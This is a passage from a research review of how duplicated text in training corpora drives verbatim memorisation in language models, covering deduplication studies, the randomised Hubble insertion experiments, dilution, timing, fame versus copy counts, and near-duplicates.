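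Deleting duplicates from the training data and training again gives more direct evidence of cause. Lee and colleagues had already done this in 2021 with three 1.5-billion-parameter models of the same design. They trained one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate pages, and one on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more.

The team then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in the training data. The table gives the share of copied tokens.

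| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14, depending on the method and the number of passes. It deleted only about 3% of the pages in one version and 7% of the tokens in the other. When Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from two of these models, the one trained without repeated strings produced about 20 times less training text than the original. They counted distinct 400-character strings instead of tokens, which may be why their factor is larger.

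The three corpora were otherwise nearly identical, so a difference this large is strong evidence that the repeated text caused most of the copying. The effect of a second pass is less clear, since it slightly increased copying in the deduplicated models but reduced it in the original one. This doesn't match the threefold increase that Kandpal and colleagues found. Only one model of this size was trained on each version of C4, so part of the difference between the columns may be due to chance.

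In a second test, Lee and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of a page. For pages with near-duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original C4 produced a nearly exact continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still continued these pages more accurately than pages that had never had a duplicate. Lee and colleagues suggest that some copies had survived the deletion. Formulaic text that is easy to predict would give the same result.

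Deduplication also can't show how recall of one passage changes as its number of copies rises from one to ten or a hundred. It changed the copy counts of a huge number of strings at once, and the researchers didn't choose those counts.

### Assigning copies at random

*Hubble* does control the number of copies of each text. The researchers started with a filtered collection of web pages and inserted extra texts, including 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies and exam questions. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions in each case.

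In an ordinary corpus, whatever causes a passage to be copied many times may also make it easier for a model to recall. People may quote the passage because it is memorable, or a program may paste it into every page of a website. Hubble assigned the number of copies at random, so a dull paragraph was as likely to get 256 copies as a striking one. With enough texts in each group, the groups have about the same mix of fame, vocabulary and predictability, so a difference in their average recall must come from the number of copies or from chance.

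The group with zero copies shows how well a model does by guessing, but only if those texts are absent from the training data. The team searched the web pages for text that matched the insertions and deleted the 7,540 documents that contained it, less than 0.002% of the total. They dropped some short texts instead of deleting every page that matched them. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models performed about as well on general tests as versions trained without them.

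For the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, the researchers measured how well loss separated texts with copies in the corpus from texts with none. The score is the chance that a random text with copies has a lower loss than a random text without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
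|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training on one copy of a text left almost no trace. At 64 copies, nearly every text had a lower loss than texts the model had never trained on. At 4 and 16 copies, the biographies and exam questions were easier to detect than the book passages, so the effect of repetition depends on the kind of text.

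A model can have a low loss on a text without being able to recite it. To test exact recall, the team gave the models the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 100 tokens they generated with the original. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, exact recall of Wikipedia passages first rose above the baseline at 16 copies. The 8B models memorised more than the 1B models at the same copy count, and needed fewer copies before the effect was measurable. The popularity of the book a passage came from made little difference.

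The models needed fewer copies to recall shorter answers. After one copy of a trivia question and its answer, the models trained on 100 billion tokens answered such trivia questions more accurately. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8B model could supply a missing detail, such as a birthplace, with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name.

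All the texts went into the same training run, so one group could have affected another. To check, the researchers trained three more 1B models, one with only the copyright-related insertions, one with only the personal information and one with only the test questions. Each behaved like the main 1B model on the texts they shared.

### A larger corpus and the timing of copies

Adding other text to a corpus weakens memorisation even if the number of copies stays the same. *Hubble* calls this dilution. It inserted the same texts, with the same copy counts, into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies for the models trained on the larger corpus.

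Forgetting between copies is a likely reason. Training on 100 billion tokens took 48,000 parameter updates, so a text with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 updates. Training on 500 billion tokens took 238,500 updates, so the same text came up about once every 15,000. A longer gap leaves more time for other text to undo the effect of each copy, as Eichin and colleagues saw in Pythia.

The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If it depended only on this, a text would need five times as many copies in the larger corpus to be recalled equally well. The study compared only two corpus sizes, which is enough to show that a larger corpus dilutes the effect of duplicates, but not that the dilution is exactly proportional to corpus size.

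To test the effect of timing, the team trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies in one half or one quarter of the training run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorised the texts. Saved versions from earlier in the run showed that it had learned them and then forgotten them. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the finished model could recite more of the texts than a model that had received the same copies throughout training.

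Putting all the copies in one quarter of the run also brings them closer together, which could itself help memorisation. But the time since the last copy must matter too, because the model forgot the copies in the first quarter, which were just as close together.

Earlier experiments on timing had given conflicting results. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Pythia predicted a model would be more likely to memorise text from late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. The review also cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. Very early in training, a model has more unused capacity but may not yet have learned enough about language to store a passage exactly.

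A model can recall two texts with 50 copies each very differently if one text's copies appear near the start of training and the other's appear near the end.

### Results from 2026

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested whether the effect of repetition depends on how a model trains. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts a piece out of the middle of a document and moves it to the end, so the model predicts that piece after seeing the text on both sides. Developers use this method to teach models to complete gaps in computer code, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, trained partly this way.

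The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with this method and one with standard training, on about 103 billion tokens of web pages and Project Gutenberg books. They divided excerpts from the books into twelve groups of 2,810 and gave each group a different number of copies in the training data, from 1 to 128. They balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were to a model that hadn't trained on the books.

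They then took ten short passages from each excerpt. Given 100 tokens, a model passed if it had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 exactly, which is easier than having to produce them on the first attempt. Of roughly 337,000 passages, the standard model still passed on only 3,279 and the fill-in-the-middle model on 2,230. Even if all of the standard model's successes had come from the group with 128 copies, it would have passed on only 12% of that group's passages.

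These rates are low partly because most of the test passages came from random points inside an excerpt, where both models did significantly worse than at the beginning. Someone who searches for one memorable sentence, or tests only the opening of a book, could therefore get a very different impression of how much a model recalls.

With more copies, the standard model's success rate rose quickly at first and then began to level off, which von Arx and Dieudonné describe as consistent with the logarithmic trend in GPT-Neo. The fill-in-the-middle model's rate rose more slowly but roughly linearly, and by 128 copies it had overtaken the standard model's. Von Arx and Dieudonné attribute this to the training format. Standard training repeats a passage identically, while fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy at a different point. Longer targets favoured the standard model, so the fill-in-the-middle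 model needed more copies to catch up.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) also measured recall by copy count in models whose training data the researchers could search in full. They sampled 1,000 documents from each corpus, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and generated ten continuations. The table shows how often the next 50 tokens matched exactly, with the number of prompts in parentheses.

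| Model and corpus | One copy | 2–9 copies | Ten or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder 7B, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder 7B, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100.0% (2) |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Common Pile is a collection of openly licensed English text, Dynaword is a Danish collection and Dolma 3 is mostly web pages. In the first two rows, recall rises from about 1% to almost 50%. But Comma's higher rate is based on 26 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 68%. The second row doesn't independently confirm the first, because DFM Decoder is Comma with a little more training, mainly on Danish text, and both models received the same prompts.

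OLMo 3 is more than four times as large as Comma, yet it completed only 2.8% of the strings with ten or more copies. Dilution may explain part of this, since OLMo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, has about 6 trillion tokens, thirteen times as many as Comma's 464 billion. Comma also trained for 2 trillion tokens, which is more than four passes over its corpus on average. A string with ten copies therefore came up about 43 times in Comma's training, but only about ten times in OLMo 3's if it made a single pass.

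The groups may also differ because "ten or more" includes both strings with ten copies and strings with ten thousand, and the Common Pile sample may have had more of the latter. Barmina and colleagues found that copies in Dolma 3 often appear next to each other in near-identical documents, so a high count there doesn't always come from many independent sources.

Exact continuations of strings with one copy are hard to interpret. Few are probably lucky guesses, since Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B completed 50-token passages from outside its training data only 0.02% of the time. But Comma was trained on most of these strings several times because of its repeated passes over the data. Biderman and colleagues also point to evidence that models often rebuild an apparently memorised one-off string from a template or a frequent pattern.

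Rare strings still account for many of Comma's exact continuations because there are so many of these strings. The 938 prompts with one copy produced about 39% of the exact continuations, while the 26 prompts with ten or more copies produced about 59%.

### Why the curves have different shapes

These studies describe the effect of copies differently, as log-linear, linear, faster than linear or having a threshold. The descriptions are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes and covered different ranges of copy counts.

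The same learning can look different in different tests. In an invented example with a 50-token passage, each fourfold increase in copies raises the probability of every correct token, as shown in the second column.

| Copies | Probability of each token | Loss | Chance of the whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.7% |
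| 256 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 60.5% |

The loss falls by a similar amount from one row to the next, so a test based on loss shows steady learning from the start. The chance of producing the whole passage is the product of 50 of these probabilities, so it rises much faster than the number of copies. Going from 4 copies to 16 makes the passage about 17 times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues also measured the production of whole passages, and this multiplication is at least part of the reason their curve was steeper than a straight line.

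If a test requires at least a 0.1% chance of reciting this passage, the model would fail at 4 copies and pass at 16, so recall seems to switch on somewhere between the two. This threshold effect probably also explains why the Hubble team needed fewer copies to detect memorisation from loss than from exact continuation.

Carlini and colleagues measured the share of many different strings that a model completed. Each string has its own threshold, the number of copies at which the model starts to complete it, which may be 5 for a predictable string and 500 for a difficult one. As copies increase, more strings pass their thresholds, so the share rises gradually. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the curve is log-linear. It must level off at both ends, because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%.

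The straight line in the fill-in-the-middle study covers only 1 to 128 copies and low success rates. Von Arx and Dieudonné warn against extending it beyond that range. The success rate would eventually have to level off as the number of copies grows.

The prompts also affect how high the curves are. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo up to 450 tokens of context, while von Arx and Dieudonné gave their models 100 tokens from random points in long excerpts. The first study also used strings that occur repeatedly in a real corpus, many of which are probably easier to predict than a page of a novel. Rates of 40% in one experiment and about 1% in another therefore don't contradict each other.

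### What this implies for commercial models

Copies very likely increase recall in large commercial models too. In both the deduplication and the controlled repetition experiments, more copies led to more recall, even though the models differed in size, training data and training method. GPT-4's recall of *Alice* almost certainly depended on the book's many copies.

The number of copies such a model needs is much harder to estimate. The largest randomised experiment, Hubble, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, thirty times as many. If the copies needed grew in proportion to the corpus, 16 copies in Hubble's corpus would be equivalent to 480 in Llama 3's. But larger models memorise text from fewer copies, which would reduce that number. No experiment has varied both model size and corpus size at commercial scale, so we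 don't know which effect is stronger.

How recall is tested also matters. GPT-4's scores on novels come from name cloze, and Hubble's trivia results suggest that models need far fewer copies to learn short answers than to recite long continuations. GPT-4 may therefore have seen enough copies of a passage to fill in its names but too few to recite the next 50 tokens.

Commercial chatbots get further training after learning to predict text. Barmina and colleagues tested only models without this stage and caution that it could increase or decrease how much training text a model reproduces.

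Even when a model's training data is public, researchers can predict average recall better than recall of a particular text. Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast which sequences a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the large one. The partly trained versions gave better forecasts, but neither method was accurate enough, and the problem remains open.

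## Is it the copies or the fame of the text?

Repeated copies make a model more likely to recite a text, but the correlation between web hits and GPT-4's recall of novels could still come largely from fame. People copy and quote famous novels, but they also review, summarise and teach them, and a model may train on all of this text. The evidence suggests that fame adds little to exact recall when the number of copies stays the same, but may add much more to recall of names and facts. Researchers haven't yet found a way to separate the effects of fame and copies for the most famous lines.

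### How fame could produce the correlation

Chang and colleagues themselves called popularity a "hidden confounder" that could explain both web hits and recall. Popularity probably also increases the number of copies of a book such as *Moby-Dick* in training collections such as Books3, and a search engine doesn't count those copies. They suggested the number of times people worldwide have read a book as a concrete measure of its popularity, but nobody can observe that number.

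A model can't observe it either. Fame affects recall only through the text the model trains on, so the question is which text matters.

Suppose readers post *Moby-Dick* online, a developer collects those pages, and the model trains on the same sentences many times. Web hits then count the copies that cause the recall. If the developer instead trains on several editions from a private book collection, web hits don't include those copies but may still rank the books correctly, because widely read books have more copies both online and in the collection. In both cases, fame increases recall by increasing the number of copies the model trains on, so duplication still explains the recall.

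Fame can also raise a model's score without exact copies of the text. Study guides name Captain Ahab, and bloggers retell the plot. A model could learn enough from them to fill in "Ahab" in a passage it had never trained on. If most of GPT-4's recall came from such discussion, deleting every copy of *Moby-Dick* from the training data but keeping the discussion would barely lower the model's score.

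The writing itself could also explain verbatim recall. People may repeat a line because its rhythm or simple wording makes it easy to remember, and the same qualities may make it easier for a model to predict. The line would then have many copies and high recall even if neither caused the other.

### How closely counts follow fame

Web hits partly measure fame. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026), which describes a system for recommending quotations, combines results from Bing, Google and Baidu into a popularity score. To check the score, human raters judged how well known 200 quotations were, with three raters per quotation. Their average ratings correlated with the score at about ρ = 0.73.

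Counts in a training corpus also tend to rise with fame, at least across a wide range. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products occur in OLMo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens of training data. These counts correlated with views of each subject's Wikipedia page, with an average ρ of 0.755.

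That figure makes the relationship look closer than it is. From 5,000 names of each type, the team kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Even if pageviews only separated these two groups, ρ would be 0.75. Within the groups, ρ averaged 0.41 for the most-mentioned names and 0.10 for the least-mentioned. Counts therefore separate famous names from obscure ones very well, but are a much poorer guide to which of two famous names is better known.

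Mozafari and colleagues also asked OLMo 3 models which of two names was more popular. The 32B model's answers correlated with the counts at 0.51 for the most-mentioned names and 0.31 for the least-mentioned, in both cases higher than the correlation with pageviews. They conclude that a model's judgements of popularity come mainly from how often names occur in its training data. This fits the idea that models learn about fame from text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of copies of a work, because a count of an author's name also includes mentions in reviews, gossip and library catalogues.

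In some systems, popularity and repetition are the same thing. The news recommender in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* trains on records of which articles people read together, so a popular article's title occurs many times in the training data. The model memorised such titles somewhat better and tended to recommend the titles it had memorised (the correlation was 0.20 for verbatim and 0.31 for approximate memorisation). With novels, researchers can try to vary popularity or repetition while holding the other constant.

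### Equal copies, unequal fame

*Hubble*, which planted texts at random in a training corpus, tested the effect of fame directly. The researchers took 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100, then inserted passages from both groups 0 to 256 times. They expected the models to memorise the popular books better, because web pages are more likely to discuss them.

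The 1B models memorised both groups about equally well. The 8B models recited slightly more of the popular passages and gave them slightly higher probabilities.

Even this small advantage may come from extra copies. Before planting the passages, the team deleted web pages that already contained them, but for passages of this length it deleted a page only if the page matched about half the passage word for word. A blog post that quoted one sentence of *Dracula* would have stayed in the corpus, and popular books are probably quoted this way more often.

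The result is good evidence that fame does little to help models of this size recall an ordinary passage exactly. It is weaker evidence about famous lines, because the team sampled passages from throughout each book. Related text might also help larger models more, since the difference appeared only in the 8B models.

*Memorization* (2025) provides similar evidence from a test of how well Llama 3.1 could reconstruct 32 books after a little further training for the task. The model generally did better on books with more reader ratings, but popularity made no apparent difference for books added to the collection after the model's training data ended. The paper takes this as a sign that those books weren't in the training data. If so, popularity alone didn't help the model reconstruct them, although the comparison covers only a few books.

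Models can learn biographical facts without seeing the same wording repeated. In a further experiment, *Hubble* replaced the repeated copies of each invented biography with paraphrases that kept every fact. When given the rest of a biography and asked to choose the missing fact from a list, the 8B model trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model on biographies repeated many times. After training on paraphrased exam questions, however, the models answered the original questions no better than chance.

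This matters for the 2023 correlations because name cloze tests recall of a name, which a model can learn from text in many wordings. Study guides and reviews of *Things Fall Apart* could have taught GPT-4 to connect yams and machetes with Okonkwo, but not to recite a whole page of the novel. Such texts contain the novel's exact words only where they quote it, and a quotation is a copy. The more of the original wording a test requires, the less fame without copies can explain a model's success, except where the text is easy to predict.

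### Equal fame, unequal copies

The opposite approach is to compare recall of equally famous texts that differ in their number of copies. Jia and Nagaraj tried this with Books3. Simply comparing books inside and outside the collection would be misleading, because people are more likely to pirate popular books. They therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should not otherwise affect recall. Books3 covers some years much better than others, so a book's chance of inclusion depends partly on when it came out.

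According to Sag, the estimated gain in name cloze accuracy was about 21–23% of the baseline for GPT models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B. If the method works, fame can't account for these gains. The method's weak point is its assumption about publication years, because newer books also have more online reviews, which could raise accuracy whether or not a book is in Books3. The gain is also in recalling names, not exact wording.

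Another way to hold fame constant is to compare different models on the same book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives extraction rates for many books in models of similar size. For *Enlightenment Now*, the rate was 5.46% in Llama 3 70B, 2.16% in Llama 2 70B, 2.21% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 1.27% in DeepSeek's 67B model. Fame alone can't explain the fourfold difference between the highest and lowest rates, but these models differ in many ways, including how long they trained, so the number of copies is only one possible cause.

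### One sentence, two models

Nik Khah (September 2026) combined these ideas, using true copy counts and testing the same sentences on two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The two families' training corpora often contain very different numbers of copies of a sentence. If copies matter, a sentence should have a relatively low loss in the model that trained on it more often.

For each sentence, Nik Khah subtracted its loss in a Pythia model from its loss in an OLMo-2 model of similar size, then took the difference between the logarithms of its copy counts in the two corpora. If more copies lower a sentence's loss, the two differences should be negatively correlated across many sentences. The sentence's fame, length, subject and writing quality are the same for both models, so their effects largely cancel out.

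The 747 sentences came from six classics: *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick*, *Frankenstein*, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, *Dracula* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the sentences had tens of copies. Nik Khah left out the first and last tenth of each book to avoid famous openings and endings.

Differences in how well the models predict an author's style don't cancel out. OLMo-2 might predict Melville's prose better than Pythia does just because its corpus contains more similar writing. If *Moby-Dick* also has unusually many copies in that corpus, this effect of style would look like an effect of copies. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book, and reported the differences between whole books separately.

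| Models | ρ within books | p | ρ between the six books |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | −0.084 | 0.016 | −0.94 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 12B | −0.065 | 0.067 | −0.49 |

Both correlations within books have the sign expected if copies affect loss, but they are tiny. At 7B, the difference in copies accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. At 13B, shuffling the losses within each book produced a correlation at least as strong as the observed one about 7% of the time.

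The correlations between books are much larger. With only six books, chance would produce a ρ of 0.94 or more in either direction about one time in sixty, so the 7B result is probably not due to chance. But it could reflect memorisation, writing style or how much each book is discussed in the two corpora. Nik Khah leans towards style, because memorisation should grow with model size and this correlation was weaker at 13B. The evidence that it weakened is thin. In a subset of 585 sentences, ρ went from −0.89 to −0.43, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.63 to +0.74, so the correlation could also have been stronger at 13B.

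The test within books could also miss a real effect. If most matches come from full copies of a novel, as Nik Khah believes, a model trains on every sentence of that novel about equally often. The counts for its sentences would then differ mainly because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break, even though the model still learns from them. The correlation within a book should therefore be near zero even if copies had a strong effect. The number of copies varies mostly between books, but Nik Khah had good reason to distrust comparisons between books.

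### Famous lines

A separate test compared sentences with different numbers of copies by how well loss distinguishes them from sentences with none. Nik Khah made the sentences with no copies mostly by replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and checked that the new sentences weren't in the corpus. As in the Hubble tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For OLMo-2 1B, the score was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. These differences could be due to chance, and the score fell as copies increased, when an effect of copies would have raised it. The score was 0.83 for twelve famous lines from works such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address, which had a median of 1,192 copies. With so few lines, the true value could be from 0.65 to 0.98.

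Famous lines have more copies than ordinary sentences, but comparing the corpora can't separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame, because the ratio between the two corpora's counts varies much less for famous lines. Nik Khah calls this a pincer because the effect of copies is faint for the sentences whose counts differ between corpora, and the counts agree for those where loss gives a clear signal.

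Rankings of famous texts are also similar across the 56 models that Nikolić tested, with an average ρ of 0.906. If this is because every developer trains on these texts in about the same proportions, comparing existing commercial models can't show whether copies or fame matters, because neither the ranking by copies nor the ranking by fame would differ between models.

Copies may not explain all of the agreement, since the models also agreed somewhat on four obscure texts that probably appeared rarely in their training data. Nikolić reports a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹⁹ that the famous and obscure texts differ by chance, but the calculation treats 1,540 pairs of models as independent when they all come from the same 56 models.

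### Why planted copies have a clearer effect

*Hubble* could detect nearly every planted book passage in its largest model after 64 copies, whereas Nik Khah found almost no sign of copies in sentences with hundreds. The two results are compatible, partly because the training data differ in size. OLMo-2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble corpus. If the effect of a copy shrinks in proportion to the size of the data, 800 copies in OLMo-2's data are equivalent to 100 in Hubble's. The table makes this adjustment and compares the two 1B models.

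| Copies in OLMo-2's data | OLMo-2 1B score | Equivalent copies in Hubble | Hubble 1B scores for passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 | about 1 or fewer | 0.52 at 1 copy |
| 10–99 | 0.59 | 1–12 | 0.50 at 4 copies |
| 100–999 | 0.57 | 13–125 | 0.55 at 16 copies, 0.73 at 64 |
| 1,192 (median) | 0.83 | about 150 | 0.73 at 64 copies, 0.999 at 256 |

The scores fit together fairly well. Hubble's model also shows almost nothing up to 16 copies and then a steep rise, and the famous lines fall within that rise. On this reading, their copies alone could produce a score of about 0.83, without any added effect of fame. The match is rough, because dilution may not be exactly proportional and the two studies used different controls. Nik Khah's controls, for example, can raise the score above 0.5 without any memorisation, because an author's own word usually fits a sentence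 better than a substitute.

The planted passages were also far longer. A 1,000-character passage has about fourteen times as many words as one of Nik Khah's sentences, which were 10 to 16 words long. Averaging the loss over more words removes much of the random variation that could hide a small effect. The short sentences also gave the models little context, and Carlini and colleagues found that recall rises sharply when the prompt includes more of the preceding text.

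The Hubble team also knew exactly how many copies it had planted, whereas Nik Khah had to rely on existing differences between two corpora, measured by searches that miss some copies.

### How far the result extends to recall

Nik Khah measured loss and did not test whether models could recite text. The result is still relevant to recall, because loss usually reveals memorisation at lower copy counts than exact continuation does. If copies barely affect the loss on a sentence, a model of that size is unlikely to recite it without more context. But GPT-4 could supply many names from these same novels, and a test of much smaller models doesn't rule out a strong effect of copies in GPT-4.

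Nik Khah stored the largest models, with 12 and 13 billion parameters, at reduced precision to fit them on one graphics card. This adds noise to the loss and weakens correlations, which could partly explain the lack of growth between 7B and 13B. The sentences were all short pieces of English literary prose, so the findings may not apply to song lyrics, legal text or computer code.

Results from the 13B model hint that copies matter. When Nik Khah replaced a word in a famous line, the average loss per token rose by 0.55 in the 1B model, 0.79 in the 7B model and 0.93 in the 13B model. This rise grew more with model size than it did for any group of ordinary sentences. Across about a hundred famous and ordinary sentences, the 13B model's rise in loss had a correlation of 0.206 with the number of copies (p = 0.039), while the smaller models showed almost no correlation.

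The lines are equally famous whichever model is tested, so Nik Khah argues that fame alone can't explain this. But a larger model might also learn more from text about a famous line. The replaced word makes that less likely, because an essay about a line would teach a model its exact wording only if it quoted the line. The statistical evidence is weak, though. With three models, chance would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine if the tests were independent.

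Nik Khah suggests that comparing two corpora with different numbers of copies of the same famous text could separate the effect of fame from that of copies, but knows of no such public pair. A developer could create one by deleting most copies of some famous lines from a corpus while keeping the essays and summaries that discuss them, then train one model on each version. If the second model recalled those lines no better than ordinary sentences, the copies had produced the recall. If it could still recite them, it must have learned them from the remaining copies and related text, or the lines must have been easy to predict.

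## Why do exact copy counts sometimes fail to predict recall?

A model can recite a passage even when researchers have removed every exact copy from its training data. The model has usually trained on slightly altered copies, or the passage is predictable enough to complete without any copies. Conversely, two models trained on some passages 128 times each but did not learn to recite them. The cause may be the training method, the size of the corpus or how recall was tested.

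### Reciting deleted passages

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of infini-gram, tried deleting memorized text from the training data in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document. It produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

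The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, or roughly 60,000, although each now had a copy count of zero. The share was similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The team then tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences. With the filter set to a run of five tokens, the retrained model completed about 1% of the sequences.

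To find out where the completions came from, the researchers searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of them. They found near-duplicates for every one. An exact filter misses a 50-token copy if a single token differs, and famous quotations stayed in the data for this reason. The filter also missed shorter overlaps, such as a page that quotes only part of a sequence.

The sequences that survived the five-token filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, could complete a larger share of these than of the sequences that survived the exact filter. The team found no case in which a model had composed an original passage that happened to match a deleted one.

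In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although it had never trained on them verbatim. Its corpus was six times as large as the earlier study's and probably contained more near-duplicates, which could explain the higher share, but the two studies also used different sequences. In both studies, a copy count of zero did not reliably indicate whether the model had trained on the content.

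Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the original wording a model needs to recall a text. They took texts of about 1,000 characters, too recent to be in the models' training data, and made 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one method, they replaced tokens at random positions with random tokens. After further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete its target text verbatim when half the tokens in each version were wrong. Different tokens were replaced each time, so the versions together contained the whole text. A search of them for any particular 20-token run from the original would almost certainly have found nothing.

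Training a model on a text cut into 25-token pieces, each surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed to make it recall the text. The number of fragments in the training data is therefore not enough to predict recall either, because how the fragments fit together also matters.

### Text that a model can complete by pattern

Models seem to memorise some passages from a single exposure. In an example on the Stanford AI Lab's blog, Pythia 6.9B received the start of a list of medical abbreviations. It correctly expanded "SGOT" to "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and continued with the next entry. The sequence it produced occurs only once in the Pile.

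But a version of the model saved before it reached that part of the training data produced the same sequence. The list pairs standard abbreviations with their full names in a regular format, so the model could have learned the names and the format from other medical texts.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that 94% of the sequences Pythia 6.9B could reproduce verbatim occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They went through the rarer 6% by hand and sorted them into four types.

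| Type | Share of the rare sequences | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose changeable parts are usually in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Text that also occurs with other spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Numbered or repeating sequences |
| Composition | 8% | Combinations of common patterns that follow a rule in the prompt |

For the variations, the low count understated the model's exposure because the model had trained on nearly the same text elsewhere. A model can predict most of the others from the prompt and common patterns.

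Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of a single exposure by adding a new web text to one training batch of a partly trained Pythia 6.9B, then continuing training for 200 steps. At best, the model could then recite about 12 tokens of the text on average, or about five if the text's tokens had been shuffled before training. One example would have even less effect in Pythia's original training, which used batches of 1,024 examples instead of 128. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise a long, arbitrary passage from one copy.

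Equal copy counts can also produce unequal recall. In a longer experiment, the team repeated ordinary and shuffled texts the same number of times, and Pythia models usually memorised longer stretches of the ordinary ones. More fully trained versions of a model also memorised more from the same number of copies. A model that already predicts a text fairly well has less left to learn, so an ordinary sentence may need fewer copies than an unusual one.

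### How near-duplicates add up

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much an altered copy contributes. They hid an invented 100-token sequence ten times in each of 100 public-domain books, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books. In some runs, all ten copies were identical. In others, they left one copy intact and replaced some tokens in each of the other nine.

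They scored how well the model's loss separated these sequences from similar ones it had never trained on, after adjusting for how predictable each sequence was. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, as in the Hubble tests.

| Copies of the sequence in its book | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
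| Ten, all identical | 0.90 |

An exact search for the whole sequence would find one copy in each of the first three cases, yet their scores range from 0.59 to 0.87. The nine copies with four tokens replaced had almost the same effect as nine exact copies. These scores measure loss after a short period of extra training, so they don't show that the model could recite the sequences.

Near-duplicates are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile also have at least one near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. For 10%, there are as many near-duplicates as exact copies, so an exact count includes only half the occurrences.

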